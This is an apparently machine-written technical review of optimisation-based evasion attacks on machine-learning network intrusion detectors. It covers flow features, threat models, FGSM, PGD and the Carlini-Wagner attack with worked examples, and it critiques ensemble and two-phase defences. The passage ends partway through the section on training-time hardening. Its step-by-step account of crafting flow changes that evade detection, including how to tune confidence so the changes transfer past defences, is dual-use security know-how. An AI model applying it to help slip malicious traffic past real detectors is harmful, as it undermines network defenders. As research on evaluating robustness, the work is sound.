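# Ensemble and two-phase defences against optimisation-based attacks on network intrusion detection, and when they fail

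## Intrusion detectors, evasion and the measurement of robustness

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic for signs of misuse or attack. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. Many newer ones use a machine learning classifier, trained on recorded traffic, to label new connections as benign or malicious, or by type of attack. "Intrusion detector" here means such a classifier.

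As with other classifiers, an attacker can often make an intrusion detector label a malicious connection "benign" by making small, computed changes to the connection's measured properties. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Optimisation-based attacks, such as the prominent Carlini-Wagner attack, find these changes by solving a minimisation problem. Researchers have proposed layered defences, which combine several models, train them on adversarial examples, or clean and screen the input before classification. The published gains are often large, but their meaning depends on what the attacker knew in the test and what the researchers counted.

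### From packets to flow records

Most of the detectors discussed here work on flow records, which summarise connections, and not on the packets themselves. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) defines a flow as a sequence of packets that pass through a network device and share certain properties. These are usually the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. A program called a flow exporter groups the packets by these values and writes one row of numbers for each flow. The row typically holds the start time, duration, packet count, byte count and a field that merges all the TCP flags, which are the control bits that open, acknowledge and close a connection. Bidirectional records keep separate counts for each direction.

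Exporters built for security research compute more features. CICFlowMeter, which was used to produce several of the common datasets, computes about 80, including byte rates and statistics on packet sizes and the times between packets. None of this requires reading packet contents, so flow-based detection also works on encrypted traffic.

The same traffic can yield different records under different exporters. Standard flow metering uses an active timeout, which closes a long-running flow after a set time and opens a new record. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that CICFlowMeter has no active timeout, and the patched versions of the tool also lack one. A detector trained on CICFlowMeter's output may therefore receive records on a working network that divide long flows differently.

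The classifier takes the row of features as a vector $x$. A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class; the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. A detector with only two classes can instead output a single score and raise an alarm for every flow that scores above a threshold. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set that threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of held-out benign flows, so that about 1% of benign traffic would raise an alarm. He also dropped addresses, ports and timestamps before training, because a model can otherwise learn which laboratory machine belonged to the attacker. Random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, are popular alternatives to neural networks for this kind of data.

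Raw features come in incompatible units. A duration may be a fraction of a second while a byte count runs into the millions, and the larger numbers would dominate the training of many models. Min-max scaling, which Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, applied, maps every feature to the range from 0 to 1:

$$x_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

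Scaling also sets the units in which an attack's size is measured. If the longest flow in the data lasts 120 seconds, a change of 0.1 in scaled duration means 12 seconds, but under another scaling it means a different amount. Zaro took logarithms and then divided by the standard deviation, so adding to a scaled value multiplies the original feature. A step of 0.2 roughly doubled the typical feature that an attacker could modify, and a step of 0.5 multiplied it by about five. Perturbation sizes from two papers are therefore comparable only when the scaling matches. Zaro computed his scaling statistics from the training sample alone, which keeps information about the test flows out of the model.

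### What the attacker knows

Evasion means altering the input to a trained model at test time, whereas poisoning means corrupting the training data or the model itself beforehand. Everything that follows concerns evasion.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can calculate how each feature affects the output. In a transfer attack, which requires less knowledge, the attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it and tries them on the real detector. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries, according to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025). With query access, the attacker submits inputs to the real detector and adjusts them according to the response. Score-based attacks use the model's numerical confidence, and decision-based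 attacks use only the final label. NIST reports that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Researchers disagree about how much of this an attacker could have against a deployed detector. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) treats white-box knowledge of a privately developed detector as highly improbable. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) states that even an attacker who holds the training data is unlikely to know the exact feature set. Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker can query the detector. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes an attacker who probes the detector repeatedly and infers success from whether an acknowledgement comes back. The threat model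 in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) rules out such feedback, partly because the defender may block the attacker's address, and leaves transfer as the only route.

What an attacker can learn from a detector probably depends on how the operator uses it. If the detector blocks traffic, the attacker can tell whether each attempt was caught, but a silent alert gives the attacker no feedback. Neither setup exposes confidence scores, so score-based attacks on intrusion detectors are mainly useful for testing.

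White-box tests have a similar use, and NIST justifies them as a way to examine a system against the worst case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences for image classifiers, says a threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. It also criticises researchers for using "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to mean slightly different things, so each paper's definition is worth reading.

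An attacker may know everything about a classifier and nothing about the defence around it. Suppose a filter cleans every flow before a neural network classifies it. Attacks computed with full knowledge of the network alone would be called white-box, but they would reveal little about how robust the combined system is. An adaptive attack is designed for the complete system, including the filter. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to run attacks with access to the full defence from end to end. The survey *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most proposed defences have eventually been defeated by new adaptive attacks.

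### Two standard attacks

Almost every study compares its results against two gradient-based attacks. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, which measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is about input $x$ with true label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), does this in one step:

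$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss grows for each feature. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every feature with a nonzero gradient by the same amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. For example, if a malicious flow has scaled duration 0.30, packet count 0.05 and byte rate 0.62, and the gradient signs are plus, minus and plus, then $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives 0.40, −0.05 and 0.72. Clipping to the valid range changes the −0.05 to 0. Nothing in the formula ensures that a real connection could have those three values together.

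Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents it as the more powerful relative of FGSM:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any feature that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. On scaled data, it also keeps each feature between 0 and 1. Because PGD recalculates the gradient at every point, it can follow a curved decision boundary that a single step would miss. It should therefore succeed at least as often as FGSM, and the 2019 checklist includes this comparison as a test of the evaluation itself. If PGD does worse, a fault in the attack or its settings is a more likely explanation than a strong defence.

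FGSM and PGD both fix the size of the change and maximise the loss, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack is also designed to keep the change small.

Gradient attacks do not apply directly to decision trees, whose output stays constant until a feature crosses a split point and then jumps. Zaro's study therefore covered all three levels of attacker knowledge. He generated adversarial examples with FGSM and PGD on a separate neural network and tested them on every detector, ran white-box PGD on his two neural detectors, and added query-based searches that also work on tree ensembles.

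### Counting successes and failures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered flows, benign and malicious, that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the same share after adversarial examples have replaced the malicious flows. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or true positive rate, is the share of malicious flows that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that raise an alarm. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that raise no alarm.

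An invented case with 10,000 flows shows how far these measures can diverge:

| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious flows, unaltered | 95 | 5 |
| The same 100 flows, altered by the attacker | 20 | 80 |
| 9,900 benign flows | 50 | 9,850 |

Clean accuracy is (95 + 9,850) / 10,000, or 99.45%. Under attack, accuracy falls only to 98.7%, although the detection rate falls from 95% to 20%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have 99% accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows labelled correctly, reflects the drop in detection better, falling from about 97% to 60%.

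The benign row is the same before and after the attack because an evading attacker has no reason to alter benign traffic. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) leaves false positives out of its results for this reason and mainly reports the detection rate. That is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it would be a mistake when comparing defences, since a defence that rejects suspicious inputs can raise the detection rate while also causing more false alarms.

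False alarms matter because benign traffic is so plentiful. In an example from Goldschmidt and Chudá, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones when benign flows outnumber malicious ones 100 to 1. Ignoring that imbalance when interpreting results is the base-rate fallacy, which *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists among the field's common pitfalls. Comparing detection rates at one fixed false-positive rate, as Zaro does, avoids much of this problem.

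Attack success rates also need careful reading, because papers divide by different totals. Alatawi divides by all adversarial examples, while *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) counts only targets that the detector had flagged before the attack. The choice hardly matters in the table above, where the first method gives 80% (80 of 100) and the second gives 79% (75 of 95), if the five flows missed at the start stay missed. It matters much more with a weak detector. Linear discriminant analysis, one of Alatawi's fifteen models, caught only 43% of unaltered attack flows, so dividing by all adversarial examples would count as evasions many flows that the model missed even when they were unaltered. For multi-class detectors, the rate also depends on what counts as an evasion, since a port scan labelled as a password-guessing attack is an error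 but still sets off an alarm. Alatawi counts an evasion only when the label is "normal".

The composition of the test set can also understate an attack's effect. Alatawi's average detection rate across the fifteen models fell from 0.87 on clean data to 0.67 when the test set included adversarial examples. The 0.67 covers both altered and unaltered attack flows, so the rate on altered flows alone must be lower. Averages over attack types have the same effect, and *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) warns that they often hide large differences between categories.

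A detector's robustness to altered versions of known attacks also does not show how well it detects new ones. Zaro's four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attack flows under the strongest perturbations of at most 0.2 that he tried. He then retrained them with one family of attacks left out and tested them on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for the random forest and to between 22.8% and 40.2% for the other three.

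### The recurring datasets

Six public datasets supply most of the results in later sections. The sizes and descriptions below come from Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey.

| Dataset | Traffic | Size | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Emulated US Air Force network, 1998 | 148,500 records | Cleaned version of an older benchmark; badly dated |
| UNSW-NB15 | Emulated small network, 2015, nine attack classes | 2.5 million flows | Some wrong labels and simulation artefacts |
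| CIC-IDS2017 | Small test network over five days, 14 attacks | 3.1 million flows | Errors in flows and labels; corrected release available |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Similar scenario on hundreds of cloud machines | 16.2 million flows | Similar errors; corrected release available |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | Twelve kinds of distributed denial-of-service flood | About 70 million flows | Covers one family of attack |
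| NF-UQ-NIDS | Four earlier datasets merged, 20 attack classes | 12 million flows | One common set of NetFlow features |

Results rarely carry over directly from one dataset to another, because the features differ. UNSW-NB15 uses features extracted with Argus and Zeek, while CIC-IDS2017 relies on CICFlowMeter, as *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes. *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) tried to remedy this with NF-UQ-NIDS, computing the same features from the packet captures of UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and two collections from internet-connected devices. In a follow-up, *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) found that a larger set of 43 NetFlow features gave better classification than the features originally designed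 for each dataset.

Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 45 papers from leading security conferences and found that CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset, used in 29% of them. Most of the papers that used it relied on the original release, which contains errors. The corrected release also needs cleaning. After discarding incomplete rows from it, Zaro had 2.1 million flows, and then removed a further 384,774 that were exact duplicates or appeared under contradictory labels.

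The way data is split into training and test sets also affects the results. Flows from a single attack session are nearly identical, and a random split puts some of them in both sets. When Zaro instead trained on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested on the rest, his convolutional neural network's detection rate on unaltered attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%. Its worst result under perturbation fell much further, from 90.9% to 80.3%.

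## How the Carlini-Wagner attack finds a small change that evades detection

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier assign the label the attacker wants, with no fixed perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks on image classifiers from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation.

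Like FGSM and PGD, the attack needs the model's gradients, so it can attack tree ensembles only by transfer. Carlini and Wagner worked with images, but the same mathematics applies to any input whose features have fixed limits, such as a flow record scaled to between 0 and 1.

### The objective

Let $x$ be the scaled record of a malicious flow, $\delta$ the change to it, and $t$ the label that the attacker wants, normally "benign". The attacker's problem is

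$$\min_{\delta} \ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $C$ gives the classifier's label, and the L2 norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original record and the altered one. Gradient descent cannot work with the label itself, which stays the same over a whole region and then switches, so it has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition on the label with a function $f$ that measures how far the classifier still is from choosing $t$. They then minimised a weighted sum:

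$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$, so the difference inside $f$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. When the confidence parameter $\kappa$ is 0, $f$ is positive as long as the "malicious" logit is higher, and lowering $f$ moves the record towards the benign side. Once the "benign" logit is at least as high, $f$ stays at zero and only the distance is left to reduce. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) identifies this as the benefit of a margin loss over the cross-entropy loss of earlier optimisation attacks. Cross-entropy keeps falling beyond the boundary, so minimising it keeps moving the input further from the original. The constant $c$ sets how much added distance the optimiser accepts for a given fall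 in $f$.

The attack succeeds more often when $f$ uses logits instead of softmax probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $f$ on images of handwritten digits. The logit version always reached a randomly chosen target label, while the same margin computed from softmax probabilities reached it in only 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they kept pixels in range. A confident network's probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and barely change when the input changes slightly, so the optimiser needs a very large $c$ to start moving the input. As the input moves, the gradient grows sharply, and $f$, weighted by the same $c$, then far outweighs the distance term. For one loss based on softmax outputs, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example.

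Defensive distillation blocked earlier attacks by training the network in a way that made its logits roughly 100 times larger. This pushed the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient those attacks used often rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In the original tests of distillation, raising the method's temperature setting from 1 to 100 cut an older attack's success from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature over the same range and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the average distance to the adversarial examples their own attack found. Distillation had stopped the older attack from finding adversarial examples without moving them farther away.

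### The algorithm step by step

The L2 version, which the other two versions build on, runs as follows.

1. Replace each feature with a new variable $w$ through $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every feature stays between 0 and 1 whatever value $w$ takes.
2. Choose a value for $c$ and run gradient descent on $w$ to minimise the weighted sum. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a standard optimiser, for 10,000 iterations.
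3. Check the label of the result. If the altered input evades the classifier, keep it if it is the closest so far, and try a smaller $c$. If it fails, try a larger one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, which Carlini and Wagner did 20 times, and return the closest successful example.

The tanh step keeps features in range without clipping them. Clipping after every iteration, as PGD does, interferes with optimisers such as Adam that carry momentum from one iteration to the next. Clipping inside the objective avoids this, but a feature that overshoots its limit then has a gradient of zero and can get stuck. Features standardised by mean and standard deviation have no natural limits, so the attacker must choose limits and rescale the tanh function to fit them.

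The attack searches for the smallest $c$ that works. On the digit images, it rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. The smallest working value gave a result within 5% of the best one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall, so Carlini and Wagner propose restarting from several random points near the original.

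### An example with two features

As an invented example, suppose a detector reads two scaled features, $a$ and $b$, computes the score $z = 3a + 4b - 2$, and flags any flow with $z$ above 0. A malicious flow at (0.6, 0.5) scores 1.8. If $z$ is the malicious logit minus the benign one, $f$ is the larger of $z$ and $-\kappa$.

The score changes fastest along the weight vector (3, 4), which has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. Moving one unit in the opposite direction lowers the score by 5, so the nearest point on the boundary is 1.8/5 = 0.36 away, at (0.384, 0.212). The score there is 0, and the detector raises no alarm.

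The same example shows why the attack has to search for $c$. After a move of length $d$ towards the boundary, the weighted sum is $d^2 + c(1.8 - 5d)$, which is smallest at $d = 2.5c$. With $c = 0.1$, the optimiser stops at $d = 0.25$, where the score is still 0.55 and the flow still triggers an alarm. The optimiser reaches the boundary only when $c$ is at least 0.144. In this linear case, any larger $c$ leads to the same point, because $f$ cannot fall below zero. In a neural network, a large $c$ makes the first steps follow the steepest fall in $f$ regardless of distance, so the search can end at a worse solution.

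With $\kappa = 0.5$, $f$ keeps falling until the score reaches −0.5. The move then has length 2.3/5 = 0.46 and ends at (0.324, 0.132).

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L2 distance is only one way to measure a change. The L0 distance counts how many features differ at all, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature. These measures favour different answers for the same flow, all with $\kappa = 0$:

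| Distance minimised | Altered flow | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.384, 0.212) | −0.216 | −0.288 |
| L-infinity | (0.343, 0.243) | −0.257 | −0.257 |
| L0 | (0.6, 0.05) | none | −0.45 |

The number of changed features has no useful gradient, so the L0 version works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack, estimates how much each feature's change contributed to the fall in $f$, freezes the feature that contributed least, and runs again with the rest. In the example, the change in $a$ accounts for 0.65 of the 1.8-point fall and the change in $b$ for 1.15, so the algorithm freezes $a$. Moving $b$ alone to 0.05 still evades detection. Freezing $b$ as well would leave nothing to change, so the algorithm stops. The number of changed features may matter more than the total distance to an attacker who controls only a few properties of a connection.

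In the L-infinity version, the distance penalises only the largest change, so an optimiser that reduces the change to one feature lets the change to another grow, and can alternate between them indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, which starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time the attack keeps all changes below it.

### Why minimal examples are fragile

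Suppose the attacker computed both L2 points on the detector above, but the network runs a slightly stricter one, with the constant −1.8 in place of −2. This raises every score by 0.2. The minimal example at (0.384, 0.212) was exactly on the original boundary, so it now scores 0.2 and triggers an alarm. The high-confidence example at (0.324, 0.132) had enough margin to still pass, with a score of −0.3.

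Small changes to the input have the same effect. If a filter in front of the original detector rounded each feature to the nearest quarter, the minimal example would become (0.5, 0.25), with a score of 0.5, and the detector would flag it. The high-confidence example would become (0.25, 0.25), with a score of −0.25, and would still pass. Carlini and Wagner had this problem with images, because pixels take only 256 values and rounding made some of their smallest changes fail. They corrected this by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Flow records raise the same issue because packet and byte counts are whole numbers.

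To test whether higher confidence helps adversarial examples transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks, each on half of the digit images, and tried examples computed on one against the other. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly from $\kappa = 0$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) likewise describes examples made at the default $\kappa = 0$ as lying close to the decision boundary and high-confidence ones as generally further away.

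These values of $\kappa$ do not carry over between networks, because $\kappa$ is a difference between logits and networks differ in the scale of their logits. Multiplying all the weights and the constant of the example detector by ten changes none of its decisions. But with $\kappa = 0.5$, the attack would then move the flow by only 18.5/50 = 0.37, and the equally rescaled stricter detector would catch the result. A study that reports $\kappa = 20$ for an intrusion detector may therefore not have tested the same margin as Carlini and Wagner did. Trying a range of values and reporting the size of the resulting changes is more informative than using any single setting.

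Because minimal examples are fragile, a defence that slightly shifts the boundary or blurs the input may stop nearly all of those computed on the undefended model. An attacker could respond by raising $\kappa$, which requires a larger change (0.46 instead of 0.36 in the example). A test at $\kappa = 0$ alone does not measure how much larger the change would have to be to evade the defence.

### DeepFool, ZOO and HopSkipJump

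DeepFool also looks for a minimal change, but without a weighted sum or a search over $c$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the exact solution for a linear classifier with score $g(x)$ and weights $v$:

$$\delta = -\frac{g(x)}{\|v\|_2^2}\, v$$

For the example detector this gives −(1.8/25)(3, 4), or (−0.216, −0.288), the same change as before. A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it by a linear function at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change, by 2% in the original experiments, to make sure the input crosses the boundary. In the example, this would lower the score to −0.036, which is not nearly low enough to pass the stricter detector.

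On one small digit classifier, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while an earlier optimisation attack took more than four seconds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest change. When Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own attack, theirs found examples closer to the original images, with an average L2 distance of 1.36 against 2.11 on the digits and 0.17 against 0.85 on small colour photographs. These averages use the easiest wrong label for each image, which is a fair comparison because DeepFool accepts any wrong label. However, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks.

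The score-based attack zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) and the decision-based attack HopSkipJump do not need the model's gradients. ZOO estimates them from queries. For instance, if raising $a$ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the slope for $a$ is about 3. Checking both sides of the current value takes two queries per feature, or 160 for one full gradient of an 80-feature flow record. HopSkipJump starts from a point that already has the wrong label, moves towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, and uses the labels of nearby points to choose its next direction. Alatawi ran both attacks on a neural substitute model and then transferred the results, so his tests do not show how well either attack would work by querying the real detectors.

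In Alatawi's tests, Carlini-Wagner L2 examples had an average success rate of 0.47 across his detectors, while DeepFool, which also stops at the boundary, was among the three attacks with median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88. Distance from the boundary is evidently not the only influence on transfer. One possible explanation is that the Carlini-Wagner runs were too short and often failed on the substitute model itself. Alatawi describes "a consistent ART configuration" for all attacks but does not list step counts or $\kappa$, so whether this happened is unknown.

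### Settings and library defaults

A weak attack can make a detector look robust, because the researcher records a failed attack if the optimiser stops before it reaches the decision boundary. Each of the attack's main settings can cause this.

The search over $c$ may stop too early. In the two-feature example, a search that starts at 0.01 and doubles $c$ after each failure finds an adversarial example on its fifth try, at 0.16, so a search limited to four tries would find none.

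The gradient descent for each $c$ may also be too short. Carlini's *l2 attack* code, which a later project adapted, uses a learning rate of 0.01, so Adam initially changes each $w$ by about 0.01 per iteration. Ten iterations would lower the example flow's score only from 1.8 to about 1.45, and reaching the boundary would take at least 55. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 5% of its final result inside 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases, which suggests that 10,000 iterations are more than their optimiser usually needs, but 10 are far too few.

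Software packages differ widely in their defaults. The table compares the original experiments and the adapted code with two libraries: MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* and the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which many intrusion-detection studies use.

| Implementation | Search steps for $c$ | Iterations per step | Maximum total | $\kappa$ |
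|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0, and up to 40 for transfer |
| Carlini (adapted code) | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| MindSpore | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The iteration totals are not strictly comparable, because ART replaces Adam's steps with a line search. The search tries several step lengths by repeated halving and doubling, so each iteration can make more progress. Whether ten iterations are enough depends on the model, and a researcher can find out only by running more. ART also defaults to an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. This makes no difference for a detector with two classes, but a detector with more classes could mistake one type of attack for another and still raise an alarm.

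Awad, Zakaria and Hassan (2025), in *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness*, tested a combined defence with ART and ran the attacks untargeted on a 15-class problem. They list 100 iterations for PGD and DeepFool but 9 for Carlini-Wagner, and give no value for $\kappa$. Their DeepFool settings match the library's defaults. The 9 could refer to either search steps or iterations within each step, but if the other setting stayed at its default of ten, the attack ran for at most 90 iterations in total. It still lowered the undefended detector's accuracy more than any other attack they tried, so short runs can be effective against an unprotected model. The figures for the defended model are more doubtful, because a longer run or a higher $\kappa$ might have recovered some of the attack's lost success.

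Olukola and Rahimi (2026) give more detail in *AMDS*, a proposal for a multi-stage defence. They also used ART, with 20 search steps and $\kappa = 0$, and cut the number of Carlini-Wagner samples to 500, half the number for other attacks, to save computation. The original paper also used 20 search steps, but Olukola and Rahimi do not state how many iterations each step had. At ART's default of ten, the total would be 200 iterations, a thousandth of what Carlini and Wagner used.

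None of these three intrusion-detection studies reports a $\kappa$ above zero. Yet Awad and colleagues and Alatawi both computed their examples on a substitute model and then tried them on other detectors, which is the case where Carlini and Wagner found that a higher $\kappa$ helps most. The attack therefore probably looks weaker than it could be, though Carlini and Wagner tested transfer on image classifiers and the gain on flow records may differ.

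Awad and colleagues and Alatawi both used networks that end in a softmax layer, so the attack must also be set to read the values that enter that layer. If the software passes it the probabilities instead, the attack minimises the version of $f$ that often failed in the original comparison, and it cannot reach a $\kappa$ of 1 or more because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

Carlini and Wagner advise designers of defences to run a powerful attack directly on the protected model, then check that high-confidence examples from an unprotected model fail to transfer to it. For the direct attack, a researcher can increase the iterations and search steps until the success rate stops rising. For the transfer test, the researcher can raise $\kappa$ and report the success rate and the size of the change at each value. Computing time should rarely be an obstacle, since none of Carlini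 and Wagner's attacks took more than a few minutes per image, even on a large image classifier with far more inputs than a flow record has features.

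## Two-phase defences: hardening in training, cleaning at test time

A two-phase defence hardens the detector during training, which moves the decision boundary, and cleans each input at test time before the detector classifies it. Both steps aim to defeat minimal adversarial examples, which tend to fail when the boundary moves or the input changes slightly.

Roshan and Zafar (2024), in *Boosting robustness of network intrusion detection systems*, designed a two-phase defence specifically against the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested it on CIC-DDoS2019. During training, they combined adversarial training with Gaussian data augmentation, which adds randomly perturbed copies of flows to the training data. At test time, they used feature squeezing to reduce the precision of each feature, then passed the result to the hardened detector.

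Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection*, credit the design with significant improvements in accuracy. Interpreting these improvements requires knowing how the attack was computed. According to Awad and colleagues, Roshan and Zafar first produced adversarial examples, then squeezed them and sent them to the hardened detector. Roshan and Zafar call the attack white-box in their title, but an attacker who computes examples in that order knows the network and not the filter in front of it.

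### Related results from 2023 and 2026

An earlier experiment shows why the Carlini-Wagner attack seemed to need a separate defence. In *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System*, Roshan, Zafar and Haque (2023) trained a small neural network on part of CIC-IDS2017, then retrained it on adversarial examples from four attacks, including the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the few features that most influence the output. The network's accuracy on clean data was 98.54%.

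| Attack | Accuracy before defence | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.95% | 98.70% |
| JSMA | 66.58% | 98.47% |
| PGD | 56.81% | 98.68% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.74% | 71.56% |

Adversarial training removed nearly all the errors caused by the first three attacks but only about a quarter of those caused by Carlini-Wagner. Even the high scores are hard to interpret because, in the published algorithm, Roshan and colleagues compute one list of adversarial examples from the test data and the original model, retrain the model on it, and then test the retrained model on the same list. If the experiment followed the algorithm literally, scores above 98% mainly show that the network learned the examples it was retrained on.

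The 61.74% is also suspicious. The attack had full access to an undefended network, so a run with enough iterations should have brought accuracy close to zero.

Roshan (2026), in *A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks*, kept the two training methods but left out feature squeezing. The defence raised accuracy from 26.49% to 96.57% under FGSM and from 49.61% to 89.20% under Carlini-Wagner. It removed nearly four fifths of the Carlini-Wagner errors, compared with a quarter in 2023. Gaussian augmentation may explain the difference, but the results without a defence differ so much that the two experiments are not really comparable.

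Carlini-Wagner again damaged the undefended detector less than it should have, and less than the single-step FGSM did. Roshan also tested a narrow range of attack settings, varying FGSM's $\epsilon$ and a "confidence noise factor" between 0.0001 and 0.0009. If that factor is the confidence parameter $\kappa$, the whole range is practically zero. In the two-feature example from the previous section, $\kappa = 0.0009$ would lengthen the attacker's move only from 0.36 to 0.3602.

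### Hardening the detector during training

The 2017 paper that introduced PGD describes adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the change $\delta$, within the budget $\epsilon$, that makes the model most wrong about a flow $x$ with true label $y$. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on these altered versions of the flows in the training data $D$. Since the worst $\delta$ depends on $\theta$, the procedure has to repeat the attack on the current model as $\theta$ changes during training.

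Many intrusion-detection studies use a version that needs less computation. Researchers generate adversarial examples once, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain the detector. It learns to handle examples aimed at its old boundary, but the procedure does not search for weaknesses in the new boundary.

Suppose retraining the detector in the two-feature example produces the stricter version, with −1.8 in place of −2. The minimal adversarial example no longer passes, so in a test that reuses it, the attack success rate would fall from 100% to 0%. But the malicious flow now scores 2.0, which puts it 2.0/5 = 0.40 from the new boundary instead of 0.36, so an attacker who reruns the attack needs a change only 11% larger.

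Gaussian augmentation replaces the worst-case change with a random one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\ \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\big]$$

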